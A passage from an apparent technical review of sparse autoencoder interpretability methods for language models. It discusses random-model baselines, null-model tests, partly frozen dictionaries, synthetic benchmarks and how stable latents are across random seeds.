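Random models might yield sparse latents because text already has a sparse structure that random layers preserve, or because random layers produce sparse structure whatever their input. The first explanation holds exactly for a single matrix, since multiplying the input by a matrix leaves its sparse code unchanged. But a transformer also has nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues ran experiments on small random MLPs.

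They generated vectors of 256 dimensions from 512 known directions, with about five active at a time. To check that a sparse autoencoder could find these directions, they matched each one to the most similar direction in the learned dictionary and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\ \cos(f_i, d_j),$$

where $f_i$ is a true direction and $d_j$ a learned one. For a middle range of sparsity penalties, the average was close to 1, so the autoencoder recovered the true directions almost perfectly.

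They then passed the vectors through an untrained two-layer MLP. There is no list of true directions for its output, so they measured how sparse a dictionary could be at a given explained variance. The control was Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as the original vectors. Dictionaries for the original vectors were much sparser than those for the noise, but only slightly sparser once both had passed through the MLP. The output of a random MLP was therefore fairly sparse even when its input had no sparse structure.

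The form of the MLP suggests why. Its hidden layer had four times as many units as the input had dimensions, so 1,024 in this case, and its output is

$$W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x).$$

This is already a weighted sum of 1,024 directions, the columns of $W_2$, with no negative weights. For noise centred on zero, about half the weights are zero on any given sample. An autoencoder could exploit this structure even though the structure comes entirely from the random network.

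Heap and colleagues also tested real embeddings from Pythia and from GloVe, an older method that assigns each word a vector. The gap between the GloVe vectors and matched noise was smaller than in the artificial data. Both became easier to describe sparsely after they passed through a random MLP. This favours the idea that random layers add some sparsity, but the experiments used a single random seed and only two layers, which is much simpler than a full transformer. They leave open which explanation matters more.

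Preservation is probably the more important of the two for auto-interpretability scores. A latent can get a good description only if its activity is related to the words in the text, and a random layer can't create that relation, even though it can make noise look sparse. The noise control supports this, since destroying the link between tokens and embeddings ruined the descriptions even though the rest of the model kept its trained weights.

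### Board-game models

A study of board games seems to contradict these results. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used transformers trained to predict the next move in written records of chess or Othello games. The records list only moves, so a model that represents the board must work out its state from them. Researchers know the correct state at every point.

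They used two measures. Coverage tests whether a dictionary contains latents for particular facts, such as a knight on f3. It treats a latent as a detector that is "on" whenever its strength exceeds some fraction of its maximum, and scores the detector by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of its detections that are correct and $R$ is the share of true cases that it detects. If a latent is on in 40 positions and 30 of them have a knight on f3, out of 50 such positions in total, then $P = 0.75$, $R = 0.6$ and $F_1 = 0.67$. Coverage is the $F_1$ of the best latent for each fact, averaged over 768 facts about which piece is on which square in chess, or 128 in Othello.

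The second measure, board reconstruction, tests whether the latents together reveal the position. For each fact, the researchers found all latents that were correct at least 95% of the time on 1,000 games. They then used these latents to predict the positions in another 1,000 games.

| Measure | Dictionary, random weights | Dictionary, trained weights | Linear probe, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
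| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries for random models did even worse than their coverage scores suggest, because a latent that is always on still gets a coverage score above zero. Such a latent has $R = 1$ and $P$ equal to the frequency of the fact, so its $F_1$ is 0.26 for a fact that is true in 15% of positions. Board reconstruction avoids this problem by requiring 95% precision, and on that measure these dictionaries recovered almost nothing.

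Karvonen and colleagues concluded that the trained models' scores come from structure the models had learned. Their result is good evidence that some latents depend on the model's computation, since the state of the board is not a property of any single token, but it does not show that most latents do. They also found that many latents in the trained models reflected surface properties of the input, such as the presence of certain tokens. The comparison did not include a probe on the random models, so we can't tell whether those models lacked information about the board or held it in a form that sparse latents do not capture.

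### Why the results differ

The three studies used different layers, kinds of randomisation and model sizes, any of which might explain why their conclusions differ. The layer seems to matter little. Heap and colleagues used the residual stream, as did Karvonen and colleagues, but the two studies reached opposite conclusions. Bricken and colleagues fitted their dictionary to the hidden layer of an MLP, where the token's embedding is not simply one term in a sum, and still found mostly simple token latents in the random model.

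The kind of randomisation doesn't explain the difference either. Shuffled weights, matched random weights and initial weights all produced single-token latents. But all three share a property that makes them imperfect stand-ins for a trained network. Consider two matrices with the same entries in different places:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

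$A$ sends both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$, so it discards the difference, whereas $B$ keeps them apart. Training can produce matrices like $A$ when a distinction is useless for prediction. Shuffling tends to undo this, so a random network may preserve more about each token's identity than the trained one does. That would help explain why single-token latents were purer in the shuffled model.

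Model size is a more plausible factor, because Heap and colleagues increased the size of the dictionary along with the width of the model. At 64 latents per dimension, Pythia-6.9B gets 262,144 latents, or about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Pythia-70M gets 32,768, which is fewer than one per token. The dictionary for the large random model therefore has room for a separate latent for every token, while in the small one some tokens must share a latent or have none. Shared latents are harder to describe, which could explain why the random models' scores came closer to the trained models' at large sizes. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific as dictionaries grow, and that this is why scores rose with model size in every version except the noise control.

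Their other experiments count against dictionary size as the main explanation. On Pythia-160M, they varied the dictionary from 16 to 128 latents per dimension, or from about a quarter of a latent per vocabulary token to two. The standard measures remained stable, and the versions ranked in the same order. The limited dictionaries for Pythia-1B had only 4,096 latents and still got similar scores. A few thousand tokens account for most ordinary text, so even a small dictionary may have enough latents for the common ones. Size also can't explain the board-game result, since those models have 512 dimensions, the same as Pythia-70M.

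The studies differ most importantly in what they measured. Auto-interpretability scores are high for any latent with an accurate description, including "the token *small*". Coverage and board reconstruction count only latents that match facts about the board, which a model has to work out from many moves. A random network has no way to learn these board latents, though it can still supply latents that are accurately described by a single token.

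The choice of activations may have widened the gap further. Karvonen and colleagues used only the token just before each of White's moves. In chess notation, this is normally part of the move number or the space after it, so it carries almost no information about the position. In Othello it is the opponent's last move, which gives the location of at least one disc. This might partly explain why the random Othello model scored higher than the random chess model, although the frequency of each fact also affects the scores.

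The results are therefore compatible. Random transformers yield many latents that track individual tokens, and these receive full credit in auto-interpretability scoring. Trained transformers also yield latents for properties that no single token reveals, but finding those requires a more specific test.

Repeating the comparison on protein models would be useful. *InterPLM* (2024) describes dictionaries of 10,240 latents for a small version of ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. Proteins are built mainly from 20 amino acids, so latents for single tokens could account for only a tiny fraction of the distinct descriptions in such a dictionary. If a random protein model produced a rich set of descriptions, those descriptions would need another explanation. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a comparison on the image model CLIP, but it randomises the dictionary rather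 than the model.

### Choosing a null model

A randomised network is one kind of null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism a researcher is looking for. Méloux and colleagues propose turning the comparison into a formal test. The researcher chooses a score, computes it for the trained model, and then computes it for $B$ null models that each have their own random values. The p-value is

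$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{null models that score at least as high as the trained model}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 20 null models matches the trained one, the p-value is $1/21$, or about 0.048. With one null model, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.5, so a comparison with a single random network has to rely on the size of the difference. The gap in board reconstruction, 0.85 against 0.01 for chess, is large enough to be convincing without a formal test, but a small gap in auto-interpretability scores would not be.

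Méloux and colleagues tried the test on probes, with 100 null models each time. They trained probes on BERT, a language model that represents whole sentences, to tell positive from negative film reviews. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on randomised copies of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, did significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers. The researchers caution that the other layers still contain this information. Much of it is present in the token embeddings and survives the random layers, and the test measures only what the trained layers add.

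A third experiment shows how much the choice of null model matters. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, and compared the results with those from models that had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and the difference was highly significant by the final layers. The trained model would probably have had a much larger advantage over models whose embeddings were also random, because the 45% was a product of training. That comparison would test what the whole model learned, rather than only what its layers contribute.

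Méloux and colleagues list several other null models and recommend that researchers report which one they used. The main options for claims about dictionaries differ as follows.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score than the null rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in place of embeddings | Trained weights, but no link to the text | The scoring method succeeds without information about the text |
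| Fully random weights | Architecture and text | Any network of this design would give the same result |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything learned in the embeddings | The embeddings alone explain the result |
| One block reset | All other trained weights | The result doesn't depend on that block |
| Partly trained model | What the model learned early | The result was already present at that stage |

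Another of their options, a random rotation of the activations, would not test an ordinary dictionary at all. A rotation $Q$ changes directions but preserves lengths, so

$$\lVert Qx - (QD)z\rVert = \lVert x - Dz\rVert .$$

If a dictionary $D$ reconstructs the original activations, the rotated dictionary $QD$ reconstructs the rotated ones with the same latents active at the same strengths, so the error, sparsity and latent descriptions are also the same. Rotation is a useful null model for claims about individual neurons, because those claims depend on particular axes. Several of these comparisons also take little compute. For example, resetting one block doesn't require retraining the model, although studying dictionaries still requires fitting a new one to the altered activations.

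Méloux and colleagues call passing a test against random networks "a very low bar". A trained network differs from a random one in many ways, so a method can detect a difference and still give the wrong explanation. Their example is a model in which two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Removing either node alone doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. One researcher could conclude that the model works through $A$, and another that it works through $B$. Both explanations predict the output perfectly, so both could easily pass a test against random networks, but each leaves out half of the mechanism. Causal methods can even produce plausible explanations for random networks.

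Dictionaries have the same weakness. In the colour-and-shape example, the "red square" latent would come from the activations of a model that had learned to recognise colours and shapes. A random network might well have no such latent, so the trained model would pass the test even though its later layers read colour and shape separately. Randomising the weights shows whether training helped to create the structure in a layer, but not whether later layers read that structure in the dictionary's units.

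Failing the test also doesn't rule out that a latent is part of the model's computation, because a model can use features inherited from the data. A latent for "small" can appear in a random model because random layers preserve information about the token, but a trained model also needs that information to predict the next word.

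## Dictionaries with random parts and tests with known answers

Randomising a model's weights shows what a trained dictionary finds in a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did the reverse, keeping two trained language models and making part of the dictionary random. They reasoned that if a partly random dictionary scores as well as a fully trained one, a high score can't show that training found the right directions. They also fitted dictionaries to artificial activations built from features they had chosen, so that they could compare the learned directions with the true ones.

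### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features. They formed each artificial activation vector by adding about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. They then fitted autoencoders with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active, so both settings matched the data.

They compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the strongest latents across a batch of inputs rather than for each input, so some inputs get more than 20 latents and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero below it. Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the input by itself.

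When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

Simple geometry helps explain how the wrong directions can reconstruct so well. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given vector, so it captures about 12% of the vector's squared length. If each further direction captured 12% of what remained, 20 directions together would capture $1 - 0.88^{20}$, or 92%. An autoencoder's one-step encoder can't choose directions that well, but with so many directions in so few dimensions, a good reconstruction doesn't require the true features.

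The researchers then gave the features very unequal frequencies, as in real dictionaries. The most common feature was active on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. TopK now recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, with an explained variance of about 0.71. All four recovered mainly the most common features.

These percentages count every feature equally, however rarely it occurs. With this distribution of frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary can therefore miss most of the features and still describe most of what is active on a typical input, but that doesn't help a researcher who is looking for something rare.

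The test is also unusually hard in one respect, because its artificial features are probably more crowded than those of a real layer. By the standard result for random directions, recovering a sparse code with $k$ of $n$ features active takes at least a constant multiple of $k\log(n/k)$ dimensions. Here that expression is about 101, and there are only 100 dimensions. For a dictionary with 160 of 73,728 latents active, one of the sizes Korznikov and colleagues used on a real model, it is about 980, and the layer has 2,304 dimensions. This comparison assumes that the real layer does not have far more features than the dictionary has latents. TopK's near-perfect result still shows that the equal-frequency data determined the directions, so the other designs failed because of how they work or how the researchers trained them.

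### More realistic artificial data

Features in language are not independent, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduces a larger artificial data set, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at once. Most of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a child feature can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent cannot be active together. The features are also less crowded, with the closest pairs overlapping by about 0.15 on average, compared with roughly 0.36 in the 100-dimensional data.

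They fitted dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of true features, because they assumed that the same is true of dictionaries for language models. They then treated each latent as a detector for the true feature it resembled most. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average $F_1$ of about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained separately on each of the 4,096 most common features, with the correct answers supplied, averaged 0.97, so the dictionaries lost some information that a linear classifier could read from the activations.

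Matching Pursuit, one design in the comparison, chooses its latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction of any design, but its latents matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, it explained more of the variance but matched the true features less well. The calculation above suggests this would happen, because a better search makes it easier to reconstruct a vector from directions that happen to overlap with it.

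Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the main obstacle is the autoencoders and their training, because the true features in their data are linear directions by construction. This is a fair conclusion about their data, but they acknowledge that some features of real networks may not be linear, and that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation to simulate.

The ranking of designs also seems to depend on the training recipe. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own settings, Matryoshka came last of four designs, with an average similarity of 0.31 between each true feature and the closest latent, while TopK came first with 0.64. The two groups used different similarity measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But Matryoshka ranked first under the other group's recipe, so its design alone probably doesn't explain why it came last here.

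Success on artificial data may not carry over to language either. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) fitted dictionaries to artificial activations built from 70 known features. When two features were present together, a wide enough dictionary activated roughly the combined set of latents it activated for each feature alone. But on real prompts, adding an adjective to a noun, as in "yellow shovel", switched off some of the latents that the noun activated alone. The dictionary may be at fault, or the model may represent a yellow shovel differently from a plain one. We can't tell which without a list of the model's true features.

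Artificial data can also test the benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, fitted 35 dictionaries to the *SynthSAEBench* data and compared their benchmark scores with how well they matched the true features. Scores on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to classify inputs by some property, tracked the true match reasonably well but levelled off too early. With 16 latents, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for almost every dictionary, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. On another benchmark, which measures how well switching off latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier, a perfect dictionary made from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

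### Freezing parts of a dictionary

For real activations there is no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used partly random dictionaries as the comparison. They fitted these to layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text. The dictionaries had 32 latents for each dimension of the residual stream, which comes to 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They call the partly random versions frozen dictionaries, and there are three kinds:

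- **Frozen decoder:** the directions that latents write stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when latents are active stay random. The thresholds and the written directions are learned.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the written directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder learns freely.

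The random directions sometimes contain information about the model. For the frozen decoder, the researchers usually drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's real activations, because this worked better than drawing them evenly from all directions. On layer 12, this choice raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

They compared the dictionaries on explained variance, auto-interpretability, sparse probing and RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. Researchers run the word "Paris" through the model, replace some of its latents' values with those for "Tokyo", and let the model continue. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes (cause) and how often the other facts stay the same (isolation).

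The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active and averaged over three runs.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

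According to the abstract, frozen dictionaries match trained ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But the probing and editing figures come from different dictionaries, and no single frozen dictionary in the table matched the trained one on every measure. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 in probing and 0.55 in editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 and 0.73.

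The appendix reports 30 comparisons for each measure, covering three layers, two designs and five frozen variants (the frozen decoder and frozen encoder each had two kinds of random start). The tests asked whether the fully trained dictionary scored significantly higher, at the 5% level. Separating the strictly frozen variants from the soft-frozen one gives these counts:

| Fully trained significantly better | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
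|---|---|---|---|
| Than strictly frozen dictionaries | 24 of 24 | 19 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Than soft-frozen dictionaries | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Most of the gaps therefore favour full training. The soft-frozen dictionary accounts for six of the ten exceptions in editing and four of the nine in probing. With only three runs per dictionary, only fairly large gaps reach significance, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally good. One strictly frozen dictionary for Llama had an explained variance of zero and scored at chance in probing, so its training had evidently failed, but excluding it would barely change the counts.

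Chanin measured the noise in the benchmarks by evaluating one dictionary for the same layer of Gemma five times and calculating how far apart two single scores must be to differ reliably. The threshold was 0.035 for probing with one latent and 0.012 with five. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.03 with one latent could therefore be noise, but its deficit of 0.05 with five is well above the threshold. These thresholds don't include variation between training runs, which can be larger.

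### Scores that do not depend on the frozen part

Auto-interpretability and probing use only a latent's activity. A frozen decoder doesn't directly restrict that activity, because the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. A latent can write a random direction but be active only on words for future dates. The soft-frozen BatchTopK dictionary's average interpretability score of 0.88 is therefore compatible with an encoder that learned a great deal.

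The frozen encoder is the more relevant comparison for these two measures, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on the auto-interpretability test, where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues show examples with convincing descriptions, such as words expressing kindness, so random detectors do sometimes pick out something coherent. But the score did distinguish a typical trained latent from a typical latent with a random detector, which scored much lower.

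Probing is different because researchers pick the best latents for each concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 candidates, even a random dictionary is likely to include a few whose activity is related to the concept. High accuracy from the best latents is therefore poor evidence about the rest of the dictionary.

RAVEL does use the written directions, but it also involves a search. The researchers train a mask $m$ that determines which latents to swap, with each $m_i$ either 0 or 1. If $z_i$ is the strength of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its direction, the edit adds

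$$\sum_i m_i\,\big(z_i^{\text{Tokyo}} - z_i^{\text{Paris}}\big)\,d_i .$$

A sum of vectors can have the right direction even if none of the vectors does. Suppose changing the country requires moving along $(1, 0)$, and the dictionary has two latents with directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. If swapping both latents raises the strength of each by 1, the edit adds $(1.6, 0)$. It succeeds although neither latent represents the country alone, so RAVEL tests what groups of latents can do rather than whether each latent is a feature of the model.

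Swapping nothing would leave every fact unchanged, giving a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of about 1, so the baseline for their average is about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma, the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 and the frozen ones between 0.49 and 0.51. The Llama scores were nearly as low. None of the dictionaries edited well on those layers, so their agreement there is uninformative. On layer 12, where editing worked, the trained dictionary scored 0.22 above the baseline and the frozen decoder only about 0.05 above it.

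### How random the soft-frozen dictionary is

The case that frozen dictionaries match trained ones in editing rests on the soft-frozen decoder, so it matters how much a limit of 0.8 allows a direction to learn. Let $r$ be a latent's random starting direction and $f$ any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The vector

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

also has length one, because $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$. Its cosine similarity with $r$ is 0.8, so the limit allows it, and its similarity with $f$ is 0.6. In 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore move nearly thirty times closer to any chosen feature than chance would put it.

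Several latents together can get closer still. If $m$ latents all lean towards $f$ in this way and their random parts are perpendicular to one another, their sum has a similarity with $f$ of

$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.36 + 0.64/m}} .$$

This is 0.73 for two latents, 0.86 for five and 0.92 for ten, because the learned part they share adds up while their random parts mostly do not. Because 160 latents are active at a time and a mask can swap any of them, a soft-frozen dictionary has plenty of room to edit accurately along a learned direction.

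Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within the permitted distance of any random start is less than $10^{-315}$. This is correct for a similarity of at least 0.8 with the start, so a soft-frozen latent will practically never align exactly with an arbitrary feature. But a latent can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature without starting unusually close to it. The calculation therefore doesn't support treating the soft-frozen dictionary as essentially random.

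They also tried stricter limits on layer 12 of Gemma. The table also includes the fully trained and strictly frozen dictionaries. Random directions are drawn uniformly in every case.

| Minimum similarity to random start | Maximum similarity to a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
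| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little the probing and editing scores fall between similarities of 0.80 and 0.95, which is a problem for anyone who uses those scores to argue that individual directions are accurate. But the bottom two rows are evidence against the idea that the directions hardly matter. Allowing each direction to move by 18 degrees, from a similarity of 1 to 0.95, raises the editing score from 0.562 to 0.681, which is three quarters of the way to the fully trained score. Explained variance makes more than half of its total gain in the same step, so small movements can evidently account for much of what a dictionary learns.

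The researchers chose 0.8 after watching an ordinary JumpReLU dictionary train. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, against 0.86 at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starts. They suggest that autoencoders may be in a "lazy training" regime, in which small adjustments to random directions account for most of the performance. But their measurements cover only the first tenth of training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a dictionary for a small arithmetic model stopped improving its reconstruction by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while agreement between dictionaries from different random starts kept growing for more than 1,000 epochs. Directions can therefore continue to converge across random starts long after reconstruction has levelled off.

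### What a frozen dictionary can test

A frozen dictionary is a null model for the dictionary's training. The language model is still fully trained, and its activations contain whatever it has learned. If a frozen dictionary scores well, learning the frozen part adds little to the benchmark score, but the language model's training may still account for most of that score. Testing this requires randomising the language model instead, as Heap and colleagues did, and a dictionary could pass either test and fail the other.

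Korznikov and colleagues also froze parts of TopK dictionaries on layer 12 and again found competitive scores. They infer that TopK succeeded on the artificial data because the setup was simplified. This doesn't follow, because if the benchmarks can't distinguish learned directions from random ones, competitive scores on them don't show that TopK's directions on real activations are wrong.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* has softened its main conclusion since the first version. That version's abstract, from February 2026, concluded that autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract of the version for ICML, a machine learning conference, concludes only that current metrics are "insufficient to certify" that the features are meaningful. The experiments support the later wording much better, because they show that several tests are weak, but they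 don't show what the dictionaries contain.

Other researchers have since found tests on which random dictionaries do worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (Yang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used latents to match items across databases and formal languages, for example to find the same theorem in two proof systems. The method gave more weight to latents active on few items. On a scale where 1 means that the correct match always came first, the trained dictionary scored 0.90 between the proof systems Lean 4 and HOL Light, and a random one of the same size and sparsity scored 0.35. The trained dictionary scored higher on all the tasks, although by only 0.98 to 0.90 on one where item names were enough to identify most matches.

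Without the weighting, the trained dictionary often did worse than the weighted random one. Rarity is useful only if a latent's activity picks out something specific, and the random latents evidently did this less well. A check in *SAE-Audit* (2026) supports this. The study named latents from the text of clinical-trial protocols and tested whether each was active on passages written to fit its name. This test did not separate trained latents from random directions, because random directions were active on almost any text. When the study instead tested each latent on passages written for a different latent's name, trained latents passed 2% to 4% of the time, while random directions and single neurons passed 36% to 66% of the time.

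A stricter test compares how latents affect a model's output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) removed a latent's contribution from an image model, then separately removed its closest counterpart in another dictionary, and compared the two changes in the output. Between trained dictionaries, the second change nearly reproduced the first for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. When the other dictionary had a frozen decoder, the second change did so for none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting.

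The zero is less impressive than it looks, because a frozen decoder could hardly have passed Li's test, whatever its encoder had learned. If two latents' directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the relative squared difference between their contributions to the layer is at least $1 - c^2$, even with identical activity and the best possible scaling. For a random direction with $c = 0.1$, that minimum is 0.99, while Li required a difference in the output of at most 0.25. A more informative weakness is that the frozen decoders left more of the variation unexplained than the trained dictionaries in every setting, even though they used more active latents. On one layer of the image model SigLIP, the frozen decoders left 14% unexplained with 929 latents active, while the trained dictionaries left 10% unexplained with 223 active.

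## How far features change with the random seed, the text and the model

Li compared dictionaries fitted to one model from different random starts. Repeated runs like these can also help show where features come from. If features are the model's own units, and the method can find them, dictionaries fitted to that model should agree whatever their starting values, while features that are units of the data should recur across dictionaries fitted to different models on the same text.

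Neither agreement nor disagreement between sets of features would settle whether they reveal the model's computation. Principal component analysis returns the same components every time it is run on the same activations, but that doesn't make them the model's units. Disagreement can also mean that the method has failed. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial activations that had true features, and three of four designs missed nearly all of them. What a comparison can show depends on whether it changes the seed, the text or the model.

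| Comparison | Data | Model | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starts | Same | Same | Different starting values |
| Dictionary sizes | Same | Same | Different size |
| Amounts of text | Different amount | Same | Same |
| Web text and chat logs | Different kind | Same | Same |
| Similar phrases, one dictionary | Different input | Same | Same |
| Two trained models | Same or similar | Different | Sometimes different |
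| Trained and random model | Same | Different weights | Same |

### Random starts

Paulo and Belrose fitted two dictionaries of 32,768 latents to an MLP in Pythia-160M. Both used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting values differed. Latents have no fixed order, so to compare the dictionaries the researchers first paired their latents using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For example, latent $a_1$ might have a similarity of 0.9 with $b_1$ and 0.8 with $b_2$, while $a_2$ has 0.85 with $b_1$ and 0.1 with $b_2$. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a total of 1.0. The algorithm instead pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for a total of 1.65.

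The algorithm paired latents once by the directions they detect and once by the directions they write. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents met both conditions, even though this threshold allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart.

Further runs added few matches. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in the other eight. If every latent had a 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% ($0.58^8$) would remain unmatched. Some latents must therefore recur in almost every run and others in almost none.

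Latents that recurred in more runs had better descriptions on average, but some unmatched ones also scored well. One dictionary had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of about 0.1. A researcher with only the second dictionary would have had no sign that the first latent was missing.

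Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, fitted 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents to one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent recurred. They counted a latent as recurring in another run if that run's dictionary had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, recurring in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. Agreement was higher than in Pythia, possibly because the dictionary was smaller, the layer was different or the test was looser, since it ignored the encoder.

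The unstable latents were also less active, each on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones. By these figures, about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token were stable and only 3 were unstable. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Counting all latents equally therefore exaggerates how much of a dictionary's activity depends on the random start.

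Descriptions of the two groups also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's and 32% of the stable group's. Unstable latents were typically about spelling, such as words starting with "Tro", whereas stable ones included latents about reflexive pronouns and phrases like "as mentioned earlier".

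Two dictionaries can also disagree about every latent but agree about the space that the latents span. Suppose one has latents along the three coordinate axes, and the other has latents along

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

Each set consists of three perpendicular directions that span the whole space, but no two directions from different sets have a similarity above 0.67, so none of the latents would count as shared. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions than the stable ones and occupied nearly the same subspace in each run.

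They reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. So a feature may fail to recur even though the information it describes is present and the method always captures it. This shows that crowding in a few dimensions can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in language models.

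The dictionary's design also affects agreement between runs. In GPT-2, a dictionary with the L1 penalty and about 62 active latents had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones. It explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK dictionary with 64 active latents. Paulo and Belrose likewise found more overlap with the L1 penalty, and less when they made TopK dictionaries larger or allowed more active latents. A penalty can favour the same distortion, such as absorption, in every run, so greater agreement doesn't mean that the latents are closer to the model's units.

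### Dictionary sizes

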